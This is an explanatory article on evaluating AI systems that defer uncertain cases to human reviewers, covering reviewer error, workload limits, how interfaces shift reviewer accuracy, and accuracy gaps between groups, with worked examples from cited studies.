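Some measures score the model and the reviewer together, on the assumption that the reviewer is always right. Kivlichan and colleagues proposed one in 2021 for moderating toxic comments, called the oracle-model collaborative AUC. It is the AUC of the combined system when a set share of cases goes to reviewers and their decisions count as correct. The researchers found that sending moderators the comments the model was least sure about worked better than the common practice of sending those with the highest toxicity scores.

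Assuming that reviewers are always right matters more when they review a larger share of cases. According to Traub and colleagues, two later studies set that share at 0.5%. Reviewers who are right 70% of the time would then lower the system's accuracy by 0.15 points compared with perfect ones. In the opening example, where people review 30% of cases, assuming perfect reviewers would raise the system's estimated accuracy from 85.4% to 94.4%.

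In Shi and colleagues' data, the committees were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. A confidence score that picked out exactly those questions would have an AUROC of 1, but passing them to the committees would have brought the system's accuracy to 78.0%, while perfect reviewers would have brought it to 100%.

An expert's mistakes can matter even when few cases are referred, if the model is very accurate. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) reports that passing 7.5% of a Qwen3 model's queries to a human expert reduces the error rate from 3% to 1%. If the 1% figure is based on treating the expert as always right, an expert who is wrong on a tenth of those queries would add 0.75 percentage points to the error rate, undoing more than a third of the reduction.

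### Grading accuracy and teachers' work

Cong and colleagues treat the accuracy-rejection curve as a trade-off between grading accuracy and teachers' work. They used gpt-oss-20b to mark short science answers as correct or incorrect. Its accuracy was 70.4% without rejection and about 90% after rejecting the 40% of answers it was least certain about. No teacher marked the rejected answers in the test, so the 90% applies only to the answers the model kept.

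| Teachers' accuracy on the rejected answers | System accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 60% | 78% |

The curve also provides a baseline that teachers need to beat to justify their time. The model's marks were right on only about 41% of the rejected answers. Since there are only two possible marks, reversing the model's marks on these answers would make about 59% of them right and bring the system's accuracy to nearly 78% without any human work.

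Teachers may be much less accurate than usual on the answers the system passes to them. Cong and colleagues' best confidence score includes an estimate of ambiguity, based on how often people gave different marks to similar answers. Teachers therefore tend to receive the answers that are hardest to mark consistently.

### Limited reviewer time

An accuracy-rejection curve shows accuracy at a rejection rate of 40% whether or not reviewers can handle that many cases. If they can handle only 100 cases a day and a fixed threshold sends them 150, the backlog grows by 50 every day, and delays or hurried decisions can cancel the benefit of review. When some cases take longer to review than others, it also makes sense to choose cases by expected gain per minute rather than per case.

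Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that decides, as each query arrives, whether to pass it to experts, based on the model's confidence and the length of the experts' queue. The reliability of each confidence level is unknown at first, and the system has to learn it from the experts' feedback, which comes after a delay and only on the queries it passes on. If it always accepts answers at some confidence level, it gets no feedback on how often they are wrong. The algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of each level's reliability when it decides what to defer. Saketos and colleagues prove that, when accuracy at each confidence level is clearly above or below the point where deferring becomes worthwhile, the algorithm's total loss compared with an ideal policy grows only logarithmically with the number of queries.

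### How the handover changes reviewers' decisions

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what the system shows them. In one condition of Shi and colleagues' study, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right when tested alone, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong.

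People therefore became less useful on the cases where their help matters most. Even if a confidence score picked out all of Sonnet's errors, passing them to these people would bring accuracy only to about 72%, instead of 78%. The records don't show that Shi and colleagues assigned people to the conditions at random, so some of the difference could come from who took part. But the difference fits another of their findings. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time.

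*Human-AI Complementarity* (Shi et al., 2025) reports that people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

Telling reviewers that the system deferred can change how accurate they are. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this with wildlife conservation data in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022). People were more accurate when they learned that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. An evaluator who collects human decisions in an ordinary labelling task, without mentioning deferral, may therefore misjudge how accurate reviewers will be when the system defers to them.

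### Groups that gain less from rejection

Rejecting uncertain answers can raise average accuracy while lowering it for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), which examined five image and text datasets. The problem was worst when models relied on misleading shortcuts. For example, a model that recognises waterbirds partly by the water behind them can be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land. A stricter confidence threshold then rejects the model's low-confidence answers, many of them right, and keeps the confident errors.

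The following example has a large group and a small one:

| | Large group | Small group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy without rejection | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Cases accepted | 700 | 40 | 740 |
| Accepted and correct | 665 | 16 | 681 |
| Selective accuracy | 95% | 40% | 92% |

Average accuracy on the cases the system answers rises by six points, but accuracy for the small group falls by ten. The system also rejects 60% of the small group's cases, compared with 22% of the large group's. If rejected cases get no answer, the small group gets answers less often, and those answers are less accurate. If people decide the rejected cases and get 90% of them right in both groups, final accuracy rises to 70% for the small group and 94% for the large group. Both groups gain from deferral, but of the 30 errors that remain per 100 cases in the small group, 24 are confident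 errors that no reviewer sees.

Jones and colleagues found that rejection helped every group when they first trained models to have similar accuracy across groups. Lee, Bu and colleagues later proved in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) that rejection also helps every group if a given confidence score means the same thing for each group.

Adding reviewers can widen or narrow the difference in error rates between groups, and testing the model and the reviewers separately doesn't show which will happen. Mozannar and Sontag tested a hate-speech classifier whose false-positive rate was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. A simulated reviewer with equal accuracy on both kinds of tweet had a gap of 0.03. But when the system used either the classifier or the reviewer, depending on which had the higher estimated confidence, the gap was 0.449,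 about twice the classifier's.

### Measuring human accuracy on referred cases

Most evaluations don't report how accurate people are on the cases the system refers to them. Measuring this requires a correct answer from a source other than the reviewer, such as a biopsy or a separate expert panel. If the reviewer's decision is recorded as the correct answer, measured human accuracy is 100% by definition.

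The sample doesn't have to be large. If reviewers are right on 70% of 300 referred cases, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. At a rejection rate of 30%, this adds only about 0.8 points of uncertainty to the estimate of the system's accuracy. Estimating accuracy separately for small groups requires a larger sample.

Reviewers should also decide a random sample of the cases the model would accept, without being told which ones those are. Their decisions show whether the system beats people working alone, and can reveal cases where people are more accurate even though the model is confident. The evaluator can then use the decisions on accepted and rejected cases to plot system accuracy against the rejection rate. The curve starts at the model's accuracy, when it rejects no cases, and ends at the reviewers' accuracy, when they decide every case. Its highest point may be anywhere in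 between.

This curve assumes that reviewers would decide each case the same way at every threshold. Once the operator has chosen a threshold, the evaluator should measure human accuracy again on the cases the system refers, with the reviewers' usual workload and on-screen information.
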